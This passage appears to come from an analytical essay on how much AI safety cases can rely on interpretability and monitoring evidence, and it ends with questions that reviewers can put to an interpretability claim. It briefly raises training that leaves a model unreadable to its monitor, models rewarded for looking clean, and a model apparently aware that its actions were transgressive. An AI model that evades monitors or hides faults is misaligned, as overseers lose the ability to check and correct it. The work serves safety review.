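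There is still a reasonable case for relying more on internal evidence. A tool's value to a developer depends on how much it adds to the other evidence, so it can become more useful as that evidence gets worse, even if the tool doesn't improve. Verbalisers have struggled to beat a good reader of the transcript when the transcript already contains the causes of a behaviour. If a model does 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing it out, that reader has much less evidence to use.

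But the same change makes the tools harder to check. Researchers often confirm a reading of activations by finding the same thing in the model's written reasoning, and they lose that check where they need the tool most. Developers who train a model until its monitor stops flagging problems may also end up with a model that the monitor can't read. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and that applies to reading activations at least as much as to reading text.

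### Questions for an interpretability claim

The disputes suggest what someone reviewing a safety case should ask when it cites interpretability:

- What does the same method report on a random network, or with random labels?
- How well does a simpler method do, such as a linear probe, a plain question to the model, or a careful reader with the transcript?
- Is the claim that information is present, or that the model uses it? If it uses it, who intervened, and what did an equally strong random intervention do?
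- Which other explanations fit the same evidence, and would they lead to a different decision?
- How many faults that nobody planted has the method caught, and how many is it known to have missed?
- Did anything in training reward the model for looking clean to this method?
- If the interpretability evidence were struck out, would the conclusion still stand?

The Sonnet 4.5 finding does fairly well on this list. It came from a simple intervention, and the claim stayed close to what the intervention showed. The claim that Mythos 5 knew its actions were transgressive raises harder questions about rival explanations and about what the transcript alone would have suggested. Current methods cannot answer the question about natural faults well, and that answer determines whether a clean result means 0.3% or nearly 5%.

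### Release dates and unfinished disputes

Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and followed it with Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, about one model every two and a half months. The disputes that ended took a median of 16 months to get from the first serious criticism of a method to an answer that both sides accepted. A company releasing models at Anthropic's pace would release six or seven in that time.

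Assessments also build on one another. The September card refers to the August risk report for its reasoning on alignment, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment risk update in the November card as a "delta", a change to the existing assessment. This saves a lot of work, but a questionable assumption about a method can carry over from one model's assessment to the next without anyone arguing for it again.

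A developer who cannot wait for a dispute to be settled could state the safety case's conclusion twice, once assuming the detector works as intended and once assuming it contributes nothing. Suppose the estimated chance of a hidden fault is 0.3% with the detector and 5% without it. If a 5% chance is acceptable, the release can go ahead while the dispute continues. Otherwise, the decision depends on the detector's reliability, which nobody has yet been able to measure.
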